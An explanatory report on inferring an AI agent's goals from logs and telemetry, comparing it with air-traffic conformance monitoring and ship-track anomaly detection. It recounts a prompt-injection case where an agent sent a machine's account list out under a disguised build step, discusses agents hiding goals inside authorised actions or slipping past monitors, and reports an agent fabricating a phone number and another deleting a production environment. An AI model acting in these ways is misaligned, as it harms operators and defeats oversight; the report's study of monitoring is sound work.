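# Auditing an AI agent's goals from external telemetry without access to its internals

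## What an outside auditor can see, and what counts as a goal

AI agents are computer programs that carry out tasks by taking many actions in a row with little supervision, such as editing files, running other software, sending messages and spending money. Some of these actions affect people outside the organisation that runs the agent, and regulators, insurers and customers may want to know what goals the agent is pursuing. They can seldom inspect its internals. Auditing an agent's goals from external telemetry means using records of what the agent did to judge what it was trying to achieve and whether it concealed that aim.

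Suppose that a company tells a coding agent to fix a fault in its website's login page, and that an auditor later receives this log:

```
10:02:11  read     bug-report-418.txt
10:02:40  read     login.py, session.py
10:03:05  run      test suite (1 of 212 tests fails)
10:03:31  copy     credentials.env  ->  /tmp/work/
10:04:18  edit     session.py (11 lines)
10:05:02  run      test suite (all tests pass)
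10:05:20  message  "Fixed the login bug."
```

The fourth line stands out because credentials.env holds the password to the customer database. The tests may need that password and run in the temporary folder. An attacker may have hidden an instruction in the bug report, which is known as prompt injection. Or the agent may be keeping a way back into the database for a purpose that nobody gave it. All three explanations fit the line equally well. An auditor could distinguish them by what happens next, such as whether the copy ever leaves the machine, and by information missing from the log, such as the text of the bug report.

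Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, tested a similar case. They told a coding agent to download and build a program. The project's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent then read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server, using a command disguised as a build step. Their monitoring tool merged 521 recorded events into 37, and a second language model read the result and concluded that the actions did not fit the stated task. The tool had more data than most outsiders get, because it also intercepted the agent's traffic with its language model in decrypted form, including prompts and replies. Zheng and colleagues argue that without that text, a monitor cannot distinguish an agent writing a data-analysis script from a hijacked agent writing a malicious one, a problem they call the "semantic gap".

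### Agents, telemetry and goals

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, asked how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control. They define AI agents as systems that act on their environment, pursue goals through multi-step planning and retain information between interactions. An agent usually consists of a language model, a set of tools and a loop that feeds the results of each step back to the model. A tool call is the model's request to use one of those tools with particular inputs, such as copying a named file to a named folder.

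External telemetry consists of records of an agent's actions and their effects that someone can collect without access to its internals. These records cover tool calls, messages, network traffic, payments and file changes. The agent's internals are its weights (the numbers set by training), its activations (the numbers it computes while running) and its private reasoning text. A third-party auditor is an overseer who neither built nor operates the agent.

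*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists four "oversight surfaces": internal activations, chain of thought (the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers), external actions, and communication between agents. An auditor who has only telemetry can use only the last two. That excludes chain of thought, which a summary of the full report, *Loss of Oversight*, ranks as currently the most informative signal for monitoring. The experts AISI interviewed disagreed over whether watching and controlling actions will be enough to prevent harm. Even if it is, that would not show that an auditor can determine an agent's goals, because a safeguard can block a dangerous command without identifying its purpose.

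In an audit, an agent's goal is the outcome its choices serve to bring about, to the extent that assuming this helps explain and predict those choices. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that we can treat a system as having beliefs and desires whenever doing so lets us predict its behaviour reliably. For Dennett, having beliefs and desires just means being predictable in this way, whatever the system's internal mechanisms.

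This makes a goal a testable hypothesis. If the coding agent's goal is to keep access to the database, the copied password should survive the clean-up and a person or program should use it later. If the agent deletes the copy as soon as the tests pass, the hypothesis becomes less likely.

Bollinger and colleagues interviewed three specialists about behavioural signs. One held that nobody can detect goals, only behaviour. Another pointed out that researchers have not established whether current AI systems have goals in the way people do. The second objection does little to weaken an explanatory definition of a goal, which requires no human-like inner state. The first is harder to dismiss, because an auditor never observes a goal and can only compare how well candidate goals explain the record. The right goal may not be among the candidates.

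An auditor working from a log also cannot vary the context in which the agent acts. Bollinger and colleagues, using a formula from Voudouris and colleagues (2026), write the probability of a behaviour as p(v | π, θ), where v is the behaviour, π the context and θ the hidden properties of the system. A laboratory can keep the system fixed, change the context and watch how the behaviour changes. The login log contains only one context and one copied file, so the auditor cannot tell from it whether the agent would have copied the file if the file had contained no password.

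### Four questions that need separate answers

Asking whether an agent "misbehaved" runs together at least four questions, and each calls for different evidence.

- Did it break a rule? The auditor needs the rule, or a plan declared in advance, to compare with the log. This comparison is conformance monitoring.
- Was it unusual? The auditor needs a picture of what agents normally do on such tasks. Flagging departures from that picture is anomaly detection.
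- What was it trying to do? The auditor needs candidate goals and some way to rank them by how well each explains the actions, which is goal recognition.
- Was it hiding that? Covert goal pursuit means acting towards an unauthorised goal while behaving so as to hide it, so the auditor needs evidence of concealment as well as of the goal.

The answers often differ. Bollinger and colleagues describe how a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, given a routine task in December 2025, deleted and rebuilt a production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. That was drastic and surely unusual, but the agent had legitimate access, and a badly judged attempt at the assigned task explains everything it did.

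In an experiment called CRUX, researchers asked an agent to publish an iPhone app, and it made up a phone number when it could have asked its operators for the real one. The researchers found out only when they read the logs afterwards. Bollinger and colleagues interpret this as the agent fabricating data to keep humans out of the process. The log clearly supports the claim of fabrication, but the motive is a further inference, because an agent that fills every required field with something plausible would have left the same entry.

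### Who holds the records

The organisation that runs the agent, called the operator, usually has the fullest record of its actions and also knows what task it was set. Without knowing the task, an auditor cannot say whether copying a password file was part of the job. The company that supplies the language model logs the requests it receives, which can show what the agent was told and what it answered, but some suppliers let business customers turn off the logging of inputs and outputs. Cloud providers can see computing use, billing and network connections, which indicate how much an agent is doing and when, but very little about why.

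Who can see what depends on how the agent is set up. When a software vendor builds an agent into its product, the vendor holds the model-level records and can compare behaviour across hundreds of clients, while each client sees only a filtered view of its own activity. When an agent runs on a local machine but sends its reasoning to a remote model, the file and process records stay on that machine, and an outsider might at most notice the connections. When an agent runs entirely on its operator's own hardware, outsiders can collect almost nothing.

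Counterparties, the people, websites and banks that an agent deals with, have the messages, requests and payments that reached them. These records cover only a small part of the agent's activity, but the operator does not control them. When an agent runs locally, a counterparty's report may be the only outside record of its actions. The public has only code repositories, company filings, incident databases and the conversations that users choose to post.

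Bollinger and colleagues list twelve traces that an outsider might look for, and rate them for feasibility and detection value. Feasibility is how reliably an analyst could detect a trace with current open-source methods, allowing for agents that mask it. Detection value is how much the analyst would learn from finding it.

| Observable trace | Feasibility | Detection value |
|---|---|---|
| User-posted transcripts of goal-directed, non-compliant or manipulative behaviour | High | High |
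| Work far more thorough than the task needs, or great skill spent on a trivial aim | High | High |
| Network traffic to the companies that run large models | Medium | High |
| Plausible justifications that obscure the true scope of an agent's operations | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies spreading across infrastructure | Low (high with regulatory access) | High |
| Procurement, budget and regulatory records that suggest an institution is drifting | High | Medium |
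| Public code activity and unsanctioned AI use, including leaked keys | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Vendors' security standing and supply chains before deployment | Medium | Medium |
| Statistical fingerprints, such as favoured domain names and cloud providers | Medium | Medium |
| Odd chains of decisions, such as routes no human would take | Medium | Medium |
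| Continuous activity at a non-human pace | Medium | Low (easily mimicked) |

These are working judgements from a literature review and 14 interviews, and Bollinger and colleagues had no confirmed case of lost control to test them on. Some look generous. To call work "more thorough than the task needs", an analyst has to know the task, and often it is the operator who has that knowledge. One interviewee called traffic to model companies the most reliable trace available, but ordinary developers now produce so much of it that volume alone means little. A connection also shows only that an agent is consulting a model, not what it is consulting the model about. Most of the other rows would help an analyst find an agent or notice that something has changed. Only the transcripts, the disproportionate effort and the misleading justifications are at all direct evidence of what an agent wants.

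Many of the most diagnostic records, including model telemetry and internal request logs, are proprietary. Bollinger and colleagues sort traces into open, semi-open and closed tiers, and find that the less accessible tiers hold richer records. One of their interviewees thought it "deeply unlikely" that companies would share such data voluntarily and saw regulation as the only realistic way to get it.

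### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. In the European Commission's online edition, Article 12 requires that these systems be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 19, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets the same minimum for providers, the organisations that develop the systems. Under Article 21, a competent authority can obtain logs from a provider by reasoned request, but only those the provider controls.

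None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems tied to the regulated products in Annex I. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The company's bug-fixing agent would normally fall outside the high-risk class. Except for certain biometric systems, Article 12 specifies what the logs are for but not what they must contain, so a compliant log need not list every tool call.

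The articles on logs do not give private auditors a right to see them. The most promising route for a third party is through the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, which has exclusive authority over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The amended Act allows the Office to appoint independent external auditors, demand information, inspect premises and order a company to retain data.

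### Tracks at sea and in the air

People who monitor ships, aircraft and drones have long had to judge intent from the outside. Ships broadcast their identity, position and course through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and aircraft broadcast their identity and position through Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). Teams that defend airports and military bases against drones, a field called counter-UAS, often receive no broadcast, so they reconstruct the drone's path from radar, radio signals and cameras. These sources all produce a track, a time-ordered record of where something was and how it moved. An agent's log is a track in an extended sense. The comparison is fair because a coastguard officer can't see a captain's thoughts, just as an auditor can't see an agent's reasoning. In both settings, nearly all the traffic is innocent, and those with something to hide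 may know they are being watched and falsify or switch off the signal.

The comparison with ship tracking is weaker when it comes to ruling out goals. A ship cannot jump, turns slowly and fits in only some ports, so every hour of movement rules out some destinations. An agent's next step can be nearly anything software can do, including writing a new tool, so seeing it copy one file rules out very little. It is also harder to identify who is acting. One engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that an agent running on a consumer device leaves the same traces as a person using it. However, an agent's log can include the wording of its messages and commands, which gives an auditor far more information than a ship's position and heading.

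### Four measures of error

Anyone who uses such records to raise alarms needs to know how often the alarms are wrong, and four relevant measures are easily confused. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without the sought behaviour that raise an alarm. The miss rate is the share of cases with the behaviour that raise none. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and the base rate is the share of all examined cases that involve the behaviour. Precision depends on the base rate, so a detector with a low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare.

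Two of these are hard to measure for AI agents. When AISI built a monitor to catch models cheating in its tests, it revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated the miss rate on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. It treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds. This caution seems right, and the estimated miss rate may also be too low, since the examples exclude any cheating that was too subtle for people to notice.

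Nobody has yet measured what share of all agents at work engage in scheming, meaning the pursuit of hidden goals while avoiding oversight. Bollinger and colleagues report that the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, searched more than 183,000 transcripts that users had posted publicly between October 2025 and March 2026 and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, or about 0.4 per cent. The true share could be far lower, because people tend to post the conversations that surprised them.

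## Comparing actions with a declared plan, as air traffic control does

Before an airliner takes off, its operator files a flight plan with its route. Air traffic controllers then give the crew clearances, which are permissions to fly a particular route, height, heading or speed. Controllers therefore know where each aircraft should be, and through conformance monitoring they can notice that one has strayed even if they don't know what its pilot wants.

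*Conformance Monitoring Approaches in Current and Future Air Traffic Control Environments* (Reynolds and Hansman, 2002) presents a five-step method that treats an aircraft straying from its plan like a faulty machine.

1. Take the clearances now in force as the plan.
2. Use a model of how aircraft fly to predict where this one should be at each moment and which way it should be heading.
3. Observe what it is really doing, by radar or from its own broadcasts.
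4. Combine the gaps between prediction and observation into one number, the residual.
5. Raise an alert when the residual passes a threshold.

To compute the residual, they divide each gap by the deviation they would accept in that quantity, then average the results over the n quantities observed:

```
residual = (1/n) × Σ |observed − expected| / accepted deviation
```

They choose each accepted deviation so that an aircraft following its plan should stay within it 95 per cent of the time. A residual of 1 means the aircraft is, on average, at the edge of normal behaviour, and they set the threshold at 1.

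### A missed turn

Reynolds and Hansman simulated an aircraft that should have turned at a waypoint but flew straight on at 300 knots. They accepted deviations of up to 0.5 nautical miles in position and 5 degrees in track angle, the direction of travel over the ground. Their model turned at 1.5 degrees per second.

A rough calculation from these settings shows that track angle reveals a missed turn sooner than position does. Eight seconds after the turn should have begun, an aircraft that has kept flying straight is 12 degrees off its expected track, so the track-angle term is 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4. It is still only about 0.07 nautical miles from its expected position, so the position term is 0.14. A monitor that averages the two terms has a residual of 1.27 and raises an alert, while one that uses position alone is still far below its threshold.

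In the simulation, detection took 23 seconds from position alone, 8 seconds with track angle added, and 4 seconds with roll angle added as well. It took less than a second from position and the autopilot's target track angle. Of these signals, the target track angle is the closest to a record of what the crew intend. An agent's nearest equivalent is its reasoning text, which an outside auditor doesn't have.

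Lowering the threshold also speeds up detection, but ordinary variations in flight then set off alerts. Adding measurements can also cause false alerts, because quantities such as roll angle are noisy. Reynolds and Hansman (2003), in *Investigating Conformance Monitoring Issues in Air Traffic Control Using Fault Detection Approaches*, measured this tradeoff using data from a Boeing 737 test flight. For each threshold, they calculated how long the monitor took to detect a deviation and its false-alarm rate, the share of readings during normal flight that would have raised an alert. Adding heading and roll to position gave a better tradeoff overall, despite the noise.

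In simulated straight flight, atmospheric disturbances delayed detection by 2 to 4 seconds at a given false-alarm rate, while flying by hand, which is less predictable than autopilot, delayed it by 15 to 20 seconds. Turns are even harder to monitor because aircraft with different autopilot settings take them differently, so a monitor can check only that the aircraft stays inside an envelope wide enough for every acceptable way of turning.

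### What the aircraft might be doing instead

An alert shows that an aircraft has left its plan. To find out what it is doing instead, Reynolds and Hansman repeat the comparison with other plans and look for the smallest residual. In one simulated flight from New York to Boston, the aircraft made a planned turn 60 seconds late, as might happen if the pilot engaged the wrong autopilot mode and then noticed. They tested four paths: the filed route, a shortcut to Boston, a straight path ahead, and a turn towards a high-security area. They discarded any path whose residual exceeded 10.

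The short cut stopped being a plausible explanation early on. After the aircraft missed the turn, flying straight on fitted its path best. Once it turned, the filed route became the best fit again and the other explanations became implausible.

So the method identified the path, but it could not have revealed that the autopilot was in the wrong mode. If the aircraft had turned towards the high-security area, its path would have been equally consistent with a lost pilot and one planning an attack. Similarly, entering restricted airspace without permission is a violation whatever the reason, so the number of violations is weak evidence of how many pilots were hostile.

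The late turn also exposes a weakness in the basic method, which is that one correct but late manoeuvre can look like two deviations. In the 2002 version of this scenario, the gap in roll angle spiked when the aircraft failed to turn on time and again when it turned while the model was flying straight. An agent that did the right things in an unexpected order would set off alerts in the same way.

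Later methods for inferring an aircraft's intent assign a probability to each possible intent. *Destination and Time-Series Inference of Moving Objects Using Conditionally Markov Sequences* (Lee and Shin, 2022) gives every destination on a list the same initial probability, then updates the probabilities as new positions arrive. Earlier methods that the paper reviews tracked several kinds of manoeuvre in parallel and scored each destination by how well the aircraft's velocity pointed towards it. Inferring the destination helps most with predictions well ahead, where extending the current motion goes wrong. But Lee and Shin assume that the true destination is on the list and never changes. Neither assumption is safe for an AI agent, whose user may change the task halfway through.

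### How often controllers' alerts are unnecessary

The best field numbers come from conflict alerts, which warn controllers that two aircraft are about to come too close. These alerts do not detect departures from a plan, but many needless ones occur because the software does not have the plan.

Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, compared 607 conflict alerts in the United States with recordings of what controllers said at the time. Controllers made no response to 62 per cent of the alerts in en-route airspace, where aircraft cruise between airports, or to 44 per cent of those nearer airports. None of these cases led to a recorded operational error. When controllers responded, they had acted before the alert for 67 per cent of the aircraft. Counting both the alerts that got no response and those that came after controllers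 had acted, Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that as many as 87 per cent of en-route alerts and 81 per cent of those nearer airports gave controllers no useful new information.

These figures are shares of alarms, not false-alarm rates, because nobody counted the pairs of aircraft that passed safely without an alert. They also depend heavily on what counts as unnecessary. An alert about a real conflict that the controller has already dealt with is redundant but not mistaken. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) used the narrower figures of 62 and 44 per cent.

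Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar tracks to judge 497 alerts and classed 47 per cent as false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts classed 313 of 315 conflict alerts as false in a system covering West African upper airspace. Both figures also give false alerts as a share of all alerts.

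Allendoerfer and colleagues give an example of a needless alert. Two aircraft at the same height appear to be converging, but one of them will start to descend in 20 seconds. The software lacks this information, so it raises an alert. Controllers could type every instruction into the system, but Allendoerfer and colleagues advise against asking them to. Controllers would have the least time to type when traffic was heaviest, which is when the alerts matter most. Auditors of AI agents could face a similar problem if a manager changes an agent's task in conversation and never updates the record. They would then be checking the agent against an outdated plan.

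Allendoerfer and colleagues also feared that so many needless alerts would lead controllers to ignore real ones. Wickens and colleagues looked for this "cry-wolf" effect and found that controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. However, controllers watch the traffic themselves and often act before the alert. An auditor who opens a log only after an alarm has no such independent view, so the finding may not apply to auditors.

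### Checking an agent against its role

An auditor can compare an AI agent's log with the agent's task, role and permissions, which take the place of the flight plan. Permissions alone make a poor plan because they can allow inappropriate actions. For example, a travel-booking agent may have permission to send email, but it should not email the customer list to a stranger.

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) builds a fuller plan, called an intent profile, from the organisation's policies, a description of the agent's role, and the developer's configuration of the agent. If these conflict, policy overrides role and role overrides configuration. The profile sets out the agent's purpose, the work it may do, the tools and data it may use and under what conditions, and what it must refuse. The user's request is not part of this trusted plan, because the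 user may be misusing the agent.

C(a, h, P) equals 1 if an action a, taken in context h, is consistent with the profile P, and 0 if it is not. The agent has kept to its profile only if C equals 1 for every action. Software can measure how far an aircraft is from its planned route in miles or degrees, but a language model has to judge whether an agent's action fits a written description.

The profile helps partly because it states the plan explicitly. Copty and colleagues tested this on 887 artificial interactions with 35 invented agents, asking a language model to classify requests as legitimate, attacks, deliberate misuse, or innocent but outside the agent's job. When the model had the original policies and configuration, its F1 score (which combines precision with the share of cases caught) for the innocent but out-of-scope requests was 8 per cent. With a profile drawn from the same material,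 the score rose to 76 per cent. Most of the improvement came from requests that the model had previously mistaken for legitimate work. The test was simpler than a real deployment, because its policies were short summaries, whereas a real company's rules would be scattered across many documents and systems.

A second test is closer to an audit, because it used records of what agents had done. Copty and colleagues ran agents in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which agents handle email, travel, banking and team messages. Attackers hid instructions in the material the agents read. Automatic checks on the agents' actions showed that the attack succeeded in 2,480 of 10,536 usable runs. Four monitors then read the user's request, the agent's tool calls, the results and the final answer. They differed in what they treated as the plan.

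| Monitor | Plan supplied | Precision | Miss rate | False-alarm rate (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only | None | 65.3% | 29.9% | 11% |
| Agent configuration | The developer's instructions and agent details | 68.4% | 8.6% | 13% |
| Intent profile | The profile | 75.9% | 6.7% | 9% |
| AlignmentCheck | The user's request | 95.9% | 8.8% | 1% |

The false-alarm rates follow from the reported precision, the share of attacks caught and the number of runs. The profile-based monitor missed the fewest attacks and was best at ranking runs by how suspicious they were. Given a random successful attack and another random run, it would score the attack higher about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for AlignmentCheck, an existing open-source monitor.

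At the threshold used in the table, however, AlignmentCheck raised far fewer false alarms, possibly because a request to pay a particular bill specifies the right actions much more precisely than a description of a banking agent's job does. The monitors also score on different scales, so another threshold might reduce the difference. AlignmentCheck's approach works only if the auditor can trust the user, as AgentDojo assumes.

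Only 97 of the runs involved no attack, so the false-alarm rates come mostly from agents that had encountered an attack and resisted it. They are weak evidence of how often a monitor would flag ordinary work. Precision would also be lower where successful attacks are rarer than in this test. More importantly for an audit of goals, every attack came from outside the agent. Copty and colleagues excluded tampering with the model's weights and did not test an agent with a hidden goal of its own.

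### Linking words to system actions

AgentSight, the monitoring tool that Zheng and colleagues built, instead checks whether what happens on the machine follows from what the agent's language model wrote. To link the two, it traces which program started which, so that it can attribute a script's actions to the agent that launched the script. It also looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model reply, and matches file names, web addresses and commands in the reply with those in the action.

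AgentSight slowed three programming jobs by an average of 2.9 per cent. Besides the attack on the machine's list of user accounts, Zheng and colleagues describe how the tool caught a research agent repeating the same failed search and showed that six coding agents were delaying one another by competing for files. These are demonstrations, and the paper does not measure false-alarm or miss rates.

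A close match between words and actions is also weak evidence of good conduct. If a model openly issues a harmful command and the machine carries it out, the words and actions match perfectly. To detect the attack on the account list, AgentSight also needed information about the assigned task.

### Why ordinary language makes a loose plan

Zheng and colleagues use the example of an instruction to find and fix a bug in a login system. An agent could reasonably read files, compile code and run tests in many different orders. The instruction specifies only the result, whereas a flight plan specifies the route as well as the destination.

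In field studies, Reynolds, Histon and colleagues (2002) found that controllers rely on the underlying structure of the airspace to simplify planning and conformance monitoring. An open-ended task gives an auditor much less structure. While an aircraft is turning, a controller can only check that it stays within a wide range of acceptable behaviour, and an auditor of an open-ended task is limited to that kind of check for the whole job.

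Inside that envelope, useful initiative and overreach can look the same. Suppose the agent sent to repair the login page finds the same fault on the payments page and fixes that too. One manager might be grateful, while another might object that nobody had approved changes to the payment system. The log would be the same in both cases, and the original instruction does not establish which manager is right. An auditor who flags every action that wasn't explicitly requested will raise many alerts about good work, while one who allows anything related to the task will miss some overreach.

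Operators could make the plan more specific by requiring the agent to list, before it starts, the files, tools and outside connections it needs, and to request a new clearance when its needs change. Copying credentials.env would then be either covered by the approved list or a clear deviation from it. But much of the work of fixing a bug is finding out what needs fixing, so the list would change often and somebody would have to review each change. A careless reviewer might also approve a list that included the suspicious step.

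Sometimes the plan itself is at fault. Reynolds and Hansman point out that if many aircraft seem to stray at once, the monitor may have the wrong wind data. Similarly, if many agents depart from their instructions at the same point, an auditor should check the instructions before suspecting the agents.

### Hidden goals that stay within the rules

Even a precise plan would not expose an agent that pursues a hidden goal through authorised actions. A smuggler can fly the filed route, and conformance monitoring will not detect the cargo. In the login example, the agent has permission to edit session.py and needs to do so for its task. If the 11 lines it changes include a subtle weakness that will let an outsider in later, the log entry looks the same as one for an ordinary repair. An auditor would have to examine the code itself, and might still mistake a deliberate weakness for a bug.

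Copty and colleagues' definition covers such cases in principle, since they count an authorised action as a violation if it serves an unintended purpose. But a monitor that reads only actions has to infer the purpose from them, and the purpose is what the auditor is trying to discover.

A purchasing agent could favour one supplier in the same way, by repeatedly choosing it from an approved list. Each purchase would conform to the plan. An auditor might detect the bias only by comparing hundreds of purchases with how other agents usually choose.

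## Comparing actions with normal behaviour, as ship monitoring does

Coastguards look for suspicious ships by anomaly detection, which means comparing each ship with how ships usually behave in the same waters. They have no equivalent of an airliner's flight plan to check against, because a ship's crew enters a destination into AIS but nobody ashore assigns the ship a path across open water. An auditor could use anomaly detection on the purchasing agent that keeps to its approved list but favours one supplier.

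The approach suits ships because most are predictable. In *Detecting Anomalous Deviations from Standard Maritime Routes Using the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process*, d'Afflisio, Braca and colleagues explain that ships in open sea seldom manoeuvre. They take the most economical route, often the shortest, and hold a nearly constant speed to save fuel.

### From past tracks to an alert

Most ship-track detectors work in five steps.

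1. Collect past AIS tracks and remove obvious errors, such as impossible speeds.
2. Build a model of normal traffic from them.
3. Calculate how probable each new stretch of track is under that model.
4. Flag the stretch if its probability falls below a threshold.
5. Send an alert to an operator, who decides whether to look further.

*Space-based Global Maritime Surveillance. Part II* (Soldi, Gaglione and colleagues, 2020) describes one way to carry out the second step. Software finds the points in past ship tracks where a ship changed speed or direction, groups nearby points into waypoints, and links waypoints that ships visited one after the other. In the paper's example, 19,009 tracks contained 162,662 such points, which the method reduced to a map of 99 waypoints and 401 links.

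Many monitoring services rely on simpler rules. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) has offered automated monitoring since 2015, and its *ABM* (2024) lists more than 20 member states and five EU bodies as users. An earlier EMSA leaflet, *Automated Behaviour Monitoring*, describes the system as rule-based. The system sends alerts when a ship drifts, meets another ship at sea, suddenly changes speed or heading, or fails to report its position. EMSA reports that in 2025 it had 1,304 of these algorithms running and received 43.3 million positions a day from about 153,000 vessels.

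### GeoTrackNet and its limit on chance alarms

In *GeoTrackNet*, Nguyen, Vadaine and colleagues (2019) replaced the map of routes with a neural network. They trained it on AIS messages from a receiving station at Ushant, off the coast of Brittany, which collected more than 4.2 million messages in three months. The network takes a ship's track so far and gives a probability for each position, speed and course the ship might have ten minutes later.

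It sorts these quantities into bins, about a kilometre wide for position, because averages can mislead. Suppose half of all ships turn left at a junction and half turn right. A model that predicts a single average position with some spread around it would give the highest probability to going straight, which no ship does. A model with bins gives high probability to both turns and almost none to going straight.

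A low probability can also mean that the network models an area's traffic poorly. When Nguyen and colleagues applied one threshold everywhere, every alarm fell in such areas. They therefore divided the sea into cells and compared each message only with others from the same cell. A message counts as abnormal if it is among the least probable 10 per cent in its cell.

By that definition, one message in ten is abnormal even in ordinary traffic, so the detector looks for stretches of track that contain too many of them:

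```
expected chance alarms = N × P(at least k of n messages are abnormal)
N = T × (T + 1) / 2
```

T is the number of messages in the track, and N is the number of different stretches it contains. A four-hour track with a message every ten minutes has T = 24 and N = 300. Three abnormal messages in a row give 300 × 0.1³ = 0.3 expected chance alarms, so such a run is unremarkable. Six in a row give 300 × 0.1⁶ = 0.0003. The detector flags a track if any stretch scores below a chosen limit.

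This calculation assumes that abnormal messages occur independently. A ship in a storm may produce a long run of them, so the limit does not guarantee how many false alarms operators will see. In practice, Nguyen and colleagues tuned the limit, starting high and lowering it to remove false positives while keeping the detections they considered true.

With that tuning, the detector flagged 25 cargo ship and tanker tracks in the last days of March 2017, and AIS experts called only one a false alarm. That track lay outside the station's normal coverage, where the network had few examples to learn from. The data had no labels showing which tracks were truly abnormal, so Nguyen and colleagues could not calculate a false-alarm rate or a miss rate. The experts were also judging only whether a track was abnormal, which is much easier than judging whether the crew had done something wrong. For example,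 one flagged ship had suddenly slowed down, perhaps because its engine failed.

The length of the record mattered too. One cargo ship went out to sea and then returned to the port it had left. The detector missed this when it examined at most eight hours of track at a time, because each part of the voyage looked normal.

### A false-alarm rate that operators can set

Another design uses a simple equation for how ships move. Wind, waves and steering push a ship's velocity about at random, but it tends to return to the cruising velocity, and the pull is stronger the further it has strayed:

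```
change in velocity = γ × (v0 − v) × time step + random noise
```

Here v is the ship's current velocity, v0 is its cruising velocity, and γ sets how quickly v returns to v0. The velocity follows an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process. Because it tends to return to v0, the model predicts the ship's position fairly precisely even after hours without a signal, which makes a real detour easier to detect.

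When the signal returns, the detector compares the ship's position and velocity with the prediction:

```
D = (observed − predicted)ᵀ C⁻¹ (observed − predicted)
```

C describes how much the observations should vary by chance, so D measures how far they deviate from what was expected, relative to ordinary variation. For a ship that has kept its cruising velocity, D follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom (two for position and two for velocity). An operator can therefore choose a false-alarm probability and calculate the threshold from it. A probability of one in 10,000 gives a threshold of about 23.5, and one in a million gives about 33.4.

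In 2018, d'Afflisio, Braca and colleagues tested this approach in *Maritime Anomaly Detection based on Mean-Reverting Stochastic Processes*, using the track of a cargo ship that had apparently met four tuna-fishing boats in the Pacific. Each boat stayed about 30 metres from the ship for some 12 hours, long enough to transfer a substantial cargo. The researchers deleted the ship's positions from two periods when it had left its normal course, one of about 14 hours and one of about five days. With the false-alarm probability set at one in a million, the detector flagged both gaps. It correctly ignored a third gap, during which the ship had sailed on as usual. But they tested only one ship, which they chose because its behaviour was already suspicious, so the test gives little evidence of how often the method would miss deviations by other ships.

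Soldi and colleagues count the operator's control over the false-alarm probability as an advantage, since false alarms are a well-known problem for maritime command centres. However, that probability applies only to ships that keep their cruising velocity. If a ship's engine fails and it drifts for 14 hours, it has departed from that velocity, so the alert counts as a correct detection. An operator could set the rate at one in a million and still spend most of the day on breakdowns. At that rate, testing each of the 43.3 million positions that EMSA receives daily would also produce about 43 chance alerts a day, even if every ship held steady.

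### What an AUC of 0.837 means in the Baltic

Oliva, Tomei and Setola (2026) tried to build geography into anomaly detection in *Geometry-Informed Maritime Anomaly Detection Using Probabilistic Roadmaps*, a study of cargo ships in the Baltic Sea, where damage to undersea cables has made unusual movements a security concern. They scattered points across the sea and linked each to its nearest neighbours wherever a straight line would not cross land. This network, called a probabilistic roadmap, gives the shortest navigable route between two places, so a ship that travels much further has taken a detour. They then trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, to separate normal voyages from anomalous ones using this comparison and other measurements, including changes of speed and heading, distance from the coast, and speed near cables.

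The researchers had 858 real voyages but very few known anomalies, so they made 858 artificial ones by altering real tracks. Some alterations made the ship weave from side to side or replaced part of its route with random steps. Others distorted the track with a neural network or roughly doubled the ship's speed within 500 metres of a cable.

On voyages held back from training, the detector scored a ROC AUC of 0.837, so it would rate a random altered voyage as more suspicious than a random real one about 84 per cent of the time. An operator has to choose a threshold, though, and at the one Oliva and colleagues used the results were these:

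| Voyage | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Altered | 122 | 49 |
| Real | 38 | 134 |

The detector missed 29 per cent of the altered voyages and raised a false alarm on 22 per cent of the real ones. Its precision was 76 per cent, but only because half the voyages in the test were altered. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more altered voyages.

Even these figures may overstate the detector's performance, because it was trained and tested on the same kinds of alteration. One of them, the change in speed near cables, directly alters a quantity that the detector measures. It is also an odd model of sabotage, since a ship dragging an anchor over a cable would be more likely to slow down than to double its speed. Oliva and colleagues also treated all the real voyages as normal, although some may have involved undetected wrongdoing. They describe the results as a "controlled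 stress test" and say that the method still needs testing on real anomalies.

The shortage of real examples affects the whole field. *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) uses a more elaborate procedure, in which a model scores how well a chosen type of anomaly would fit at each moment of a track. The resulting tracks may be more realistic, but they still reflect what researchers think suspicious ships do.

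### How many maritime alerts prove worth acting on

Published figures on how often ship-track alerts are followed up are hard to find. The closest available are for CleanSeaNet, a European Maritime Safety Agency service that looks for oil spills in satellite images. It identified 7,731 possible spills in 2022 and 2023, and the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List reports that member states checked only 44 per cent of them. Portugal checked 2 per cent of its 570 alerts.

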